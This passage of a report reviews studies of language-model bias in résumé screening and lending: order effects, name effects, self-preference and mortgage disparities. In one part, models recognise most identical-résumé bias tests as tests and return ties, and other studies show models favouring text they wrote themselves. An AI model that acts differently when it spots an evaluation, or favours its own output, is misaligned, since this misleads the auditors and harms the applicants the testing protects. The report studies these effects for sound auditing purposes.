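When a model chooses among three résumés, the middle position can also have an advantage. GPT-4o-mini chose the first résumé 90% of the time when comparing the best résumés, but it chose the middle one in 86% of trials with good résumés, 92% with mediocre ones and 82% with weak ones. Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the middle one only for good résumés, choosing it 47% of the time, and Llama 3 8B didn't favour it at any quality level. A recruiter who knows that the first and last positions can have an advantage may therefore still overlook a bias towards the middle.

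Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model may compare each candidate with a typical standard learned in training, and so overrate the first candidate if that person is above the standard and underrate them if below. They acknowledge that this would explain the order effects in pairs but not the bias toward the middle position.

The researchers deliberately chose résumés that were close in quality, so their results are a poor guide to how large these effects would be in an ordinary pool of applicants. But recruiters are most likely to want help with close cases.

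Order can also distort a test for bias. In pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time, close to the 93.6% for same-sex pairs. When Llama 3 8B compared good résumés, it chose women listed first 96% of the time and men listed first 61% of the time. A tester who always listed the woman first could not separate the effect of her position from any preference for women. The hiring experiments in the next section, including those by Rozado and by Vohra and Ravikiran, also found order effects.

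### A harmless tie-break or the worse candidate?

If two applicants are equal, choosing the first is arbitrary, but the employer doesn't end up with a worse employee. The damage is greater if the order makes the model choose someone it would otherwise rank lower. Yin and colleagues use a small example to show why the two situations can look identical at temperature zero.

Suppose a model scores applicant A at 5 and applicant B at 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whoever comes first. A wins 5.2 to 5.1 when A comes first, and B wins 5.3 to 5 when B does. Each applicant wins once, just as they would if their scores before the bonus were equal.

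A higher temperature adds randomness. In the example, the model adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first applicant's total, with every value equally likely.

- If A comes first, A wins when 5.2 plus the random amount is at least 5.1, so the amount must be −0.1 or more. That covers 0.5 of a range 0.8 wide, a probability of 0.625.
- If B comes first, B wins when 5.3 plus the random amount is at least 5, so the amount must be −0.3 or more. That covers 0.7 of the range, a probability of 0.875.

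Coming first adds 0.5 to either applicant's probability of winning, but B is more likely to win than A would be from the same position. B wins with a probability of 0.875 when listed first and 0.375 when listed second, so over an equal number of trials in each order, B wins 62.5% of the time. If the model had valued both applicants at 5, whoever came first would have won with a probability of 0.75, and each would have won half the trials. Repeated answers at a higher temperature can therefore reveal a preference that doesn't show at temperature zero.

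The researchers call a preference *robust* if the same person wins in both orders at temperature 0. It is *fragile* if the winner depends on the order at temperature 0 but one person wins more often overall at temperature 1. If neither person wins more often at temperature 1, the model is *indifferent*, and the order only breaks a tie.

They ran 600 comparisons for each of 12 combinations of model and quality level, using two names that had little effect on the results. In five combinations, one résumé won significantly more often. Four of these results were too strong to be explained by the number of tests. The largest gap came from Llama 3 8B, which chose one mediocre résumé 66% of the time. At temperature zero, the order of the résumés could still have led the model to choose the other applicant.

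In this experiment, "worse" only means less preferred by the model, since nobody established which résumé an employer should choose. The audit by Roy and colleagues did establish this, because its stronger résumés contained qualifications that the weaker ones lacked.

### Do newer models still have this problem?

*Fragile Preferences* tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which were already old, small models when it appeared. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the work with the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, but only with paint colours for a child's room, a task they had included because it involves no names or careers. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern for colours, choosing the first one 91% of the time among ideal colours and 2% of the time among harsh ones.

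In 2026 tests, the effect of answer order varied widely between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models compare written answers in both orders at temperature zero and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.038 and GPT-5.4 by 0.083. The worst model, the small Qwen 3 8B, was off by 0.192, although it gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers reran the same requests.

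A low figure on this measure can be misleading because opposite order effects cancel out. In *Fragile Preferences*, Llama 3 8B chose the first résumé 82%, 83%, 8% and 0% of the time at the four quality levels. The average is 43%, only 0.07 from an even split, so the model would look slightly less biased than GPT-5.4. Testers should also count how often the verdict changes when the order does, separately for strong and weak applicants.

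Flips were common in several of the newer tests. Among 16 of the models that Norman and colleagues studied, the median flip rate was 9% on everyday questions and 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose between summaries. The share of verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

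Order effects also depend on the task, so a good result on one kind of text does not guarantee a good result on résumés. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 0.041 in the test by Norman and colleagues. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall lean on the same material.

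Norman and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results. In these 2026 tests, the models judged texts, not people, except in the audit by Roy and colleagues, which used models with public weights. An employer that uses a large commercial model still has to run the check on the applications it receives.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest way to avoid order effects is to score each applicant in a separate request. The model then can't compare applicants, but it doesn't need to for criteria such as whether someone holds a bookkeeping certificate. Separate scores also show when two people are too close to call, which a forced choice hides.

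*ConFit v3* (2026), a system for matching résumés to jobs, has a model rank the 20 most promising résumés for each job. The résumés average about 1,240 tokens and the job advertisements about 580. We can use these lengths to estimate how much text the model must read for each job, excluding instructions and answers.

| Method for 20 applicants | Requests | Tokens to read |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 25,000 |
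| Each applicant separately | 20 | 36,000 |
| One list in 20 rotated orders | 20 | 507,000 |
| Every pair, in one order | 190 | 580,000 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 380 | 1,160,000 |

Du and Liu (2026) point out in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* that separate scoring takes more computation than a single list because the model has to read the advertisement 20 times. But it takes far less than any thorough way of balancing the order. Comparing every pair among *n* people in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons, which grows quickly with the number of people. A recruiter can limit the computation by scoring everyone separately and comparing only the people near the cutoff.

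#### Showing both orders

For those close cases, the recruiter can ask about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the same person wins both times, the order did not decide the result. The other outcomes are a reversal, a tie in one order only, and a tie in both. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* recommends counting them separately, because a single consistency figure can hide the differences between them.

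Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of people, each in both orders. It picks the same person both times in 60 pairs, picks a different person in 20, calls a tie in one order only in 12, and calls a tie in both orders in 8. Its verdict depends on the order in 32 pairs. The other 68 are consistent, but only 60 of them have a winner.

A common rule is to treat any disagreement between the two orders as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows that this can make results worse. The rule improved Gemini Flash's results by 4.7 percentage points, and the gains for three other models were too small to distinguish from chance. But on deliberately tricky pairs, it made every model worse by 3 to 13 points, because those pairs had a clear right answer and the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

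Fragile preferences explain the loss. When swapping the order changes the winner, one person may still be better, so an employer should record the pair as unresolved rather than equal. The section on abstention discusses what should happen next.

#### Rotating positions

Lists are harder to balance than pairs. Four people can appear in 24 orders and ten people in 3,628,800, so testing every order soon becomes impractical. Rotation needs only as many orders as there are people. For applicants A, B, C and D, the recruiter can use ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put each person in each place once.

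Simple rotation puts each person in each place once, but it doesn't balance who follows whom. B comes right after A in three of the four orders, which matters if a strong résumé makes the next one look worse. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB also put each person in each place once, and each person comes right after each of the others exactly once. This set has four orders, the same number as simple rotation.

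Du and Liu distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a label such as "A", which a model may have picked up from multiple-choice tests in its training data. If an applicant is "Candidate A" in every order, rotating the order doesn't remove the label's advantage. The recruiter should also reassign the labels each time, so that whoever comes first is always A.

Shuffling the list once at random is the option that needs the least computation, and it stops alphabetical order from favoring the same surnames every time. But each applicant's result still depends partly on chance, and the employer can't tell which applicants the shuffle helped.

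### Does averaging over orders work?

Yin and colleagues argue that neither randomizing the order nor averaging the results fully removes order effects. If a model always chooses whichever of two people comes first, each wins half the time across the two orders, and the average is a tie even when the model rates one of them higher.

The paper's example supports a narrower conclusion, that averaging fails when there are only a few verdicts and they hardly vary. At temperature zero, averaging the two verdicts erases B's lead. At the higher temperature, averaging over both orders gives B 62.5% of the wins, which restores the lead. The paper recommends asking many times at a higher temperature in every order, which is also a form of averaging.

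Recovering the preference this way takes many requests. By the standard sample-size formula, a tester needs about 120 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a share of 62.5% from an even split. A model that always runs at a temperature of 1 already gives varied enough answers to try this.

More answers don't always help. If the bonus for coming first rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the first applicant wins every time despite the random amounts, and A and B tie however many trials are run. Similarly, in the experiment, GPT-4o-mini always chose whichever of the best résumés came first and whichever of the weak ones came second, even at a temperature of 1, so averaging its verdicts could not show which résumé it rated higher.

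Averaging scores preserves more information than averaging verdicts. In the original example, A scores 5.2 when listed first and 5 when listed second, for an average of 5.1. B scores 5.3 and 5.1, for an average of 5.2. B therefore ranks higher after only two requests, even at temperature zero. This works perfectly because the example gives everyone the same bonus for being listed first, which a real model may not do.

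Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, tested the effect of averaging scores over different orders of search results. A small model scored up to 20 documents in one request, and a fixed cutoff determined which ones were kept. The researchers then shuffled the documents and compared the sets kept, dividing the number of documents in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.439 when they used single orders and 0.707 when they averaged the scores over ten orders. For two shortlists of ten people, those figures would mean about six names in common without averaging and about eight with it, so about two of the ten places would still depend on which orders the employer used.

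A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. It reached the same overlap of 0.707 with a single order. But when it scored sets of chatbot answers to find the best and the worst, reordering the answers changed the resulting pair 49% of the time, even though the researchers broke ties with a rule that ignored the order. When the order also decided ties, the figure rose to 85%.

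Frohmann and colleagues also found that a document's score changed with the other documents in the request, even when the order stayed the same. Rotation cannot correct for this, because every rotation contains the same documents. This is especially a problem for employers that split a large pool into batches, since an applicant's score may depend on who else is in the batch. Scoring each applicant separately avoids both order and group effects, and for 20 résumés the model reads about a fourteenth as much text as it would with 20 rotated lists.

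## Hiring: whether a name changes the judgment

An applicant's name should matter as little as their place in a list. Published studies disagree about whether names affect models' judgments. Among those that find an effect, some report that models prefer white men, others that they prefer women and Black applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that the studies differ in their models, applications, cues and measures all at once, so comparing two of them can't isolate the cause. But some models appear in more than one study, which helps explain part of the disagreement.

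### Early results pointed both ways

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three *embedding models*, language models that turn a text into a long list of numbers instead of writing answers. Software can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job advertisement. The researchers added names to more than 500 public résumés from nine occupations and checked whose names appeared most often among the 10% that matched best. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

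The race result depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as the Black men's names, which roughly matches the relative size of the two groups in the United States. When the researchers used equally rare white names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have favoured names more for being familiar than for being white. Even then, Black applicants would still tend to be at a disadvantage, since distinctively Black names are also rarer among real applicants.

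*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that write answers. In the version published in 2025, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, reports this pattern for leading models even when qualifications were identical.

Two other studies from 2024 either found no such penalty for Black men or reported a bias against men in general. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. When Gaebler and colleagues gave eight models applications for teaching jobs, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern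 when the researchers reworded the request, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly white one.

In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest, but only as a hypothesis, that post-training may be responsible. In this stage, developers adjust a model that has already learned from text, partly to correct its biases.

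### Choosing between a man and a woman

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports the most consistent preference for women. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. Rozado then showed 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same occupation, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked who was better qualified. In a separate conversation, each model received the same two CVs with the names swapped.

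The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 valid answers. All 22 models significantly favoured women. When the models' answers were pooled, the preference was also significant for every occupation except carpenter, where it could have been chance. A model that judged only the CVs would pick the same CV after the names were swapped, and so choose one man and one woman. To reach 56.9%, the models must have chosen the woman both times in at least 14% of the pairs.

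When Rozado added a line stating each applicant's gender, the women's share rose to 58.9%. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" for men and "Candidate B" for women produced a new bias, with A winning 52.3% of the time. The gender gap disappeared once Rozado assigned the two labels equally to men and women. Listing pronouns gave both men and women a small advantage. When only one of the two applicants listed them, that applicant won 53.0% of the time.

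When the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, men and women received almost the same scores. Women averaged 0.09 standard deviations higher, a negligible difference, and no single model showed a significant one. The paired CVs were deliberately similar, so the name would probably matter less in a pool with obvious differences in quality. Rozado argues that finalists for a real job are often just as closely matched.

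Position mattered more than gender. The first applicant won 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured whoever came first.

Rozado (2026) tested a wider range of decisions in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a follow-up for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. The study had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations, including promotions, board appointments, layoffs and evictions. When being chosen was a benefit, the models picked women 56.4% of the time with a gender field and 54.1% with names alone. The only two beneficial situations without a significant difference were medical. When being chosen was a harm, the models picked men 51.3% of the time, a negligible difference.

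A general preference for women doesn't easily explain this asymmetry, because models with that preference would also have spared women from layoffs at a similar rate. Rozado doesn't establish the cause. The race results were weaker still. Pooled across models, white applicants were chosen for beneficial outcomes very slightly less often, and the difference vanished when Rozado removed the line stating applicants' ethnicity.

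### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether the direction of the name effect had changed over time. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. Fourteen models assessed each applicant separately, at temperature zero, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

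GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved applicants with white names at a rate 2.12 percentage points higher than those with Black names. That is close to the 2.1-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap.

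The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

These averages don't show how often the answer changed within individual pairs. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or about 15%, but its overall gap was only 3 points because most of these differences cancelled out. An applicant could still lose an interview because of one. Gao and colleagues did not rerun identical requests, so some of the differences may have come from small computational variations. Others may reflect the particular names.

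Model age can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 is the only one of the fourteen models from 2023, so it is the only "before" model in the comparison. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants when it rated real teaching applications from 1 to 5. Model size may also matter. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released a few months later, had no clear preference.

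### Higher salaries for men: the name or the wording?

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate salaries instead, and found a consistent advantage for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert with ethics training.

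When instructed to consider the entire profile, every model gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between racial groups varied much more by model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. The race results are also harder to interpret because the models often failed to identify which group a résumé was meant to represent. They labeled only 8% of the white versions as white.

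The male and female versions differed not only in name but also in title, pronouns and stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for a man or "empathetic" for a woman. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the other cues, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and paired each kind of header (name, title and pronouns) with each kind of wording. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they tested four models.

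The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

| Role and model | Male instead of female header | Male instead of female wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| Recruiter: DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
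| Recruiter: Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Recruiter: Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |
| Senior expert: GPT-4o-mini | −0.19%* | 1.49% | 1.29% |
| Senior expert: DeepSeek | 0.45%* | 1.51% | 1.96% |
| Senior expert: Llama | 1.99% | 1.68% | 3.67% |
| Senior expert: Mistral | 0.47%* | 2.85% | 3.32% |

Male wording raised the salary in all eight cases. The male header clearly raised it in only four, where it accounted for 32% to 59% of the combined gap. The reported range of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore includes the effect of wording as well as the name.

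The wording effect may not be discrimination, because the wording included job roles that employers might pay differently, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. But if men and women describe similar work in different words, a model that rewards the "male" wording will still assign women lower pay. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that found women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often used "repaired" and "competed". Deleting the name from a résumé would not remove these words.

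### A large audit that found no clear name effect

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains the disagreement. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. The researchers looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care first).

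The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they took 12 invented applicants or patients and gave each one 40 different names, each signalling a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the four cases differed in quality as well as race, so the request did not look like a test for bias. Across many requests, every racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

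The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 comparisons the researchers had planned met their threshold for statistical significance. The comparisons covered every combination of three fields, three question forms, and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's). The researchers set a stricter threshold than the usual 5% level, at which about two of the 36 would look significant by chance.

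The ratings still leaned slightly towards Black applicants. In hiring, Black names gained an average of 0.047 points on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), equivalent to one extra point for about one applicant in 21. In lending, the gain was 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074). Taken alone, the lending result would occur by chance about once in 400 times, which missed the stricter threshold of roughly once in 700. In triage, the difference was 0.003 points. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points.

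#### What can the audit rule out?

A study that is too small can miss a real difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. They took the sizes from the charity benchmark: 0.090 rating points, and 0.067 places in a ranking of four, or about one place lost in every 15 rankings.

The tests ruled out rating effects of that size in all three fields, though only narrowly in hiring. To rule out the ranking penalty for Black applicants in hiring, the researchers needed more data, which they collected after seeing their first result and reported separately. With the extra data, the largest penalty still compatible with the results was 0.052 places. The study could reliably detect only ranking effects of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 places in triage, so it could have missed a penalty in those fields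 as large as the one in the charity benchmark.

The researchers also checked their method by adding known differences to the triage rankings. When they added a difference of 0.50 places, they measured 0.48, and when they added 0.25, they measured 0.19. They could not reliably distinguish added differences of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The dispute is about differences this small, so the equivalence tests are better evidence than this check.

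The audit covers only five models, short instructions and 12 invented people per field, and it signals race and gender through names alone. Most models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off. When the researchers switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This exploratory check gives no reason to think that reasoning makes the name effect worse.

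#### When the model recognises a test

The usual correspondence test gave no information about rankings. When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race.

Vohra and Ravikiran then showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each was for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the identical-application requests as fairness or bias tests, including those that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood, but only 2% of the disguised requests. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as a multiple-choice option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised requests, and for 74% of similar requests that contained no demographic contrast. The multiple-choice results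 therefore mostly reflected the suggested answer. An employer can't conclude from ties on identical résumés that a model will ignore names in a real pool, where no two résumés are the same.

When the researchers reworded the instructions in a side test, the ratings of Black applicants seemed to drop by 0.32 points relative to white ones. They noticed that the Black names in that test were on weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for those with white names. After they corrected for this, the drop was 0.01. Anyone who tests on a subset of applications should check that every group still has the same mix of strong and weak ones.

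Position in the list again had a measurable effect. The person listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. That was roughly twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that position mattered more.

### Why the studies disagree

The main studies asked different things of different models.

| Study | Models | Cues | Answer | Favoured group |
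|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, up to early 2024 | Names and pronouns | Score from 1 to 5 | Women; generally minority applicants |
| Rozado | 22, mostly 2024–25 | Names | Choice between two | Women |
| Rozado | The same 22 | Names | Score from 1 to 10 | Women, very slightly |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Names | Yes or no | GPT-3.5: men and white applicants; later models: women and Black applicants, or nobody |
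| Keita and colleagues | 5, mostly older | Names, titles, pronouns and wording | Salary | Men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, from 2026 | Names | Score, yes or no, or ranking with ties | Nobody clearly |

Whether GPT-4o-mini favours men or women depends on the cue. It favoured women when Rozado made it choose between two CVs, but gave men higher salaries in the experiment by Keita and colleagues. The men's advantage in that experiment came from words like "decisive" rather than from their names. With the wording held constant, GPT-4o-mini gave men slightly lower salaries than women, a difference that could be chance, so the two results don't conflict.

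This doesn't work for DeepSeek. It also favoured women in Rozado's pairs, but in the recruiter role it gave a higher salary to a man's name even with identical wording. The model may treat a request to estimate a salary as a request to predict what the person will earn, and men earn more on average. Asking who is better qualified doesn't invite that prediction. Vohra and Ravikiran mention an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favoured some groups in hiring choices but assigned them lower salaries. An employer who uses a model to suggest pay should therefore test that task separately, even if the model shortlists men and women equally.

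The form of the question also changes the size of the effect. Rozado had models choose between two similar CVs, so even a slight preference could decide the result. When the same models scored the CVs separately, they showed almost no preference. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and found no clear preference, but they also used newer models, so their study can't show how much of the difference comes from allowing ties.

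For recent models that score applicants separately, the evidence suggests that the name alone has a small effect, more often in favour of women and minority applicants than against them. The effect may be larger in a real screening system. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The section on reducing name effects covers how instructions and context change the result.

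Names are only one of many irrelevant cues. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models had become less biased by explicit race and gender but still showed significant bias related to educational background.

### Should a model favour disadvantaged applicants?

Some people consider a preference for women or Black applicants a fault, just like the opposite preference. Others think favoring these applicants may be fair because it offsets disadvantages they face elsewhere.

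The case for equal treatment is clearest from the position of a man who loses an interview to an equally qualified woman. He did nothing to cause the disadvantages that women face, and the employer can give him no job-related reason for the decision. American law also prohibits hiring decisions based on race or sex. Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

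The best argument for correction is that two identical résumés may not represent equal achievement. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment showed that applicants with Black-sounding names had to send more applications for each callback. If a Black applicant has faced such obstacles throughout a career and still has the same record as a white applicant, that record may be evidence of greater ability or persistence. Judging the two résumés as equal would then underrate the Black applicant. Wilson and Caliskan, citing Drage and Mackereth, make the related objection that the usual methods for removing bias treat sameness between groups as the ideal and ignore the imbalances of power behind hiring.

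Even people who agree that groups should have fair results must choose what to equalise. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. In each group, a model approves 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. It approves 40 qualified and 10 unqualified men, so 80% of the approved men are qualified. It also approves 16 qualified and 16 unqualified women, so only half of the approved women are qualified. The error rates are the same for both groups, but the share of approved applicants who are qualified is not. As Rozado notes in the follow-up report, no imperfect model can equalise both when one group has a higher proportion of qualified applicants.

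Whether or not hiring should correct for past disadvantage, the preferences in these experiments are a poor way to do it. In Rozado's test of CV pairs, the preference for women tended to be stronger in occupations where women were already common (a correlation of 0.48), whereas a deliberate correction would favour women most where they were least common. The preference also varies between models, and it helps applicants only if the model associates their names with the favoured group. A Black applicant called John Williams might get no benefit, even if he had faced all the disadvantages the correction is meant to offset.

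An employer that wants to widen opportunity can advertise more broadly or drop requirements that the job doesn't need. It can explain and measure these choices and defend them in court. It can't do the same with a hidden preference inside a screening model, so it should treat that preference as a defect even if it favours a group the employer wants to help.

### Résumés written by the screening model

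Applicants increasingly use language models to write their applications, which creates another irrelevant cue. A model may prefer text it wrote itself, a tendency called *self-preference*.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Several models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

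After the researchers controlled for measurable features of the writing, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model would choose its own summary about 91 times out of 100 and the human-written one about 9 times. The controls can't capture everything that makes writing good, so the researchers also asked people to compare some of the summaries. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human-written ones.

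In simulated hiring, a language model chose four résumés from each pool of ten. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five people, with the same work history but different summaries, one written by a human and one by the model. Résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. For comparison, résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The advantage may be smaller in real hiring, because the simulation gave the model little besides the summary to distinguish the two versions of each person.

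Self-preference was weaker and less consistent when both summaries came from language models. GPT-4o even preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) examined this situation with newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10.

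When the scoring models received only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained an average of 0.45 points. Adding the CV cut the largest average advantage to 0.12 points. Self-preference reached 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. Employers can therefore reduce the effect by always supplying the CV with the letter.

A small advantage for one applicant can still keep another from getting an interview. Pagan and colleagues compared 25 strong candidates with 25 weaker ones for each job and gave the two groups letters from different models. In the worst combination, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones only because of which model wrote the letters. The lowest-scoring letters came from two small models that people can run free on a laptop, so applicants who can't pay for a better model may be at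 a disadvantage regardless of their names.

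## Credit: checking the decision and the written reasons

Most hiring experiments end with a score or a choice. In lending, a refusal also produces written reasons, which the lender may have a legal duty to give the applicant. A tester who counts only approvals won't see those reasons or what the model wrote in the file before the decision.

### The writing in a credit file

Suppose a bakery owner asks a bank for a loan to buy a second oven. She explains in her own words why she needs it and why her income fell last winter. An analyst writes a memo about her accounts and circumstances, then recommends approval, refusal or approval with conditions. If the bank refuses, it sends her the reasons. A language model could read or write any of these documents.

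A model's summaries, recommendations and reasons for refusal can each treat people unequally even when approval rates are equal. A summary may leave out one applicant's explanation for a bad winter but keep a similar one from a more fluent writer. A recommendation may be to approve two people but charge one of them more. A wrong reason for refusal may lead an applicant to try to fix something that was never a problem.

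Memos leave the most room for judgments of character. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) used loan officers' notes on farm borrowers to help predict default. In one note, the officer recorded a borrower's "composed and gracious demeanour" and his good relations with his wife and neighbours. A model that reads such impressions can't check them, and a model that writes memos in the same style has to infer or invent them.

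Bias can also enter through a routine question about a bank statement. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added deposits from invented senders to the statements of mortgage applicants and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. They flagged 92.4% when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. GPT-5.5 flagged no deposits from people with English, Spanish or French names, but flagged 70% of those with personal names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script.

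The question was only which deposits "could" be foreign, so flagging a name in Arabic script isn't plainly a mistake. But a deposit from someone with an English name could also come from abroad, and an underwriter who relies on the answer might demand extra documents from one applicant and not another. Toles and colleagues reduced the problem by having the models rate their confidence in each flagged deposit from 1 to 5 and keeping only those rated 5. The average gap for personal names fell from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 no longer flagged any of those names.

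### Early experiments that stated the applicant's race

Approval rates for real borrowers can't show whether a lender discriminates, because groups may differ in risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025) studied about 80,000 personal loans priced by a conventional algorithm. They found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than other loans, which suggests that the pricing favoured Black borrowers. Experiments with language models avoid this problem by keeping applicants' finances the same.

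Bowen, Stein and colleagues reported the first large mortgage experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024). They took 1,000 real American applications from 2022, gave each one three different credit scores, and submitted each version with the applicant labelled Black and then white, for a total of 6,000 requests. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced approvals by the same amount. For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, puts the gap in human lenders' refusals at 1 to 2 percentage points after accounting for the risk factors that researchers can observe.

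The gap was wider for weak applications, reaching 13.3 points when the credit score was one standard deviation below average. The gap was much smaller when Bowen and colleagues signalled race less directly. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 10 basis points. Naming the city with the largest Black population in a state, instead of the one with the smallest, raised rates by 6 basis points and had no clear effect on approvals.

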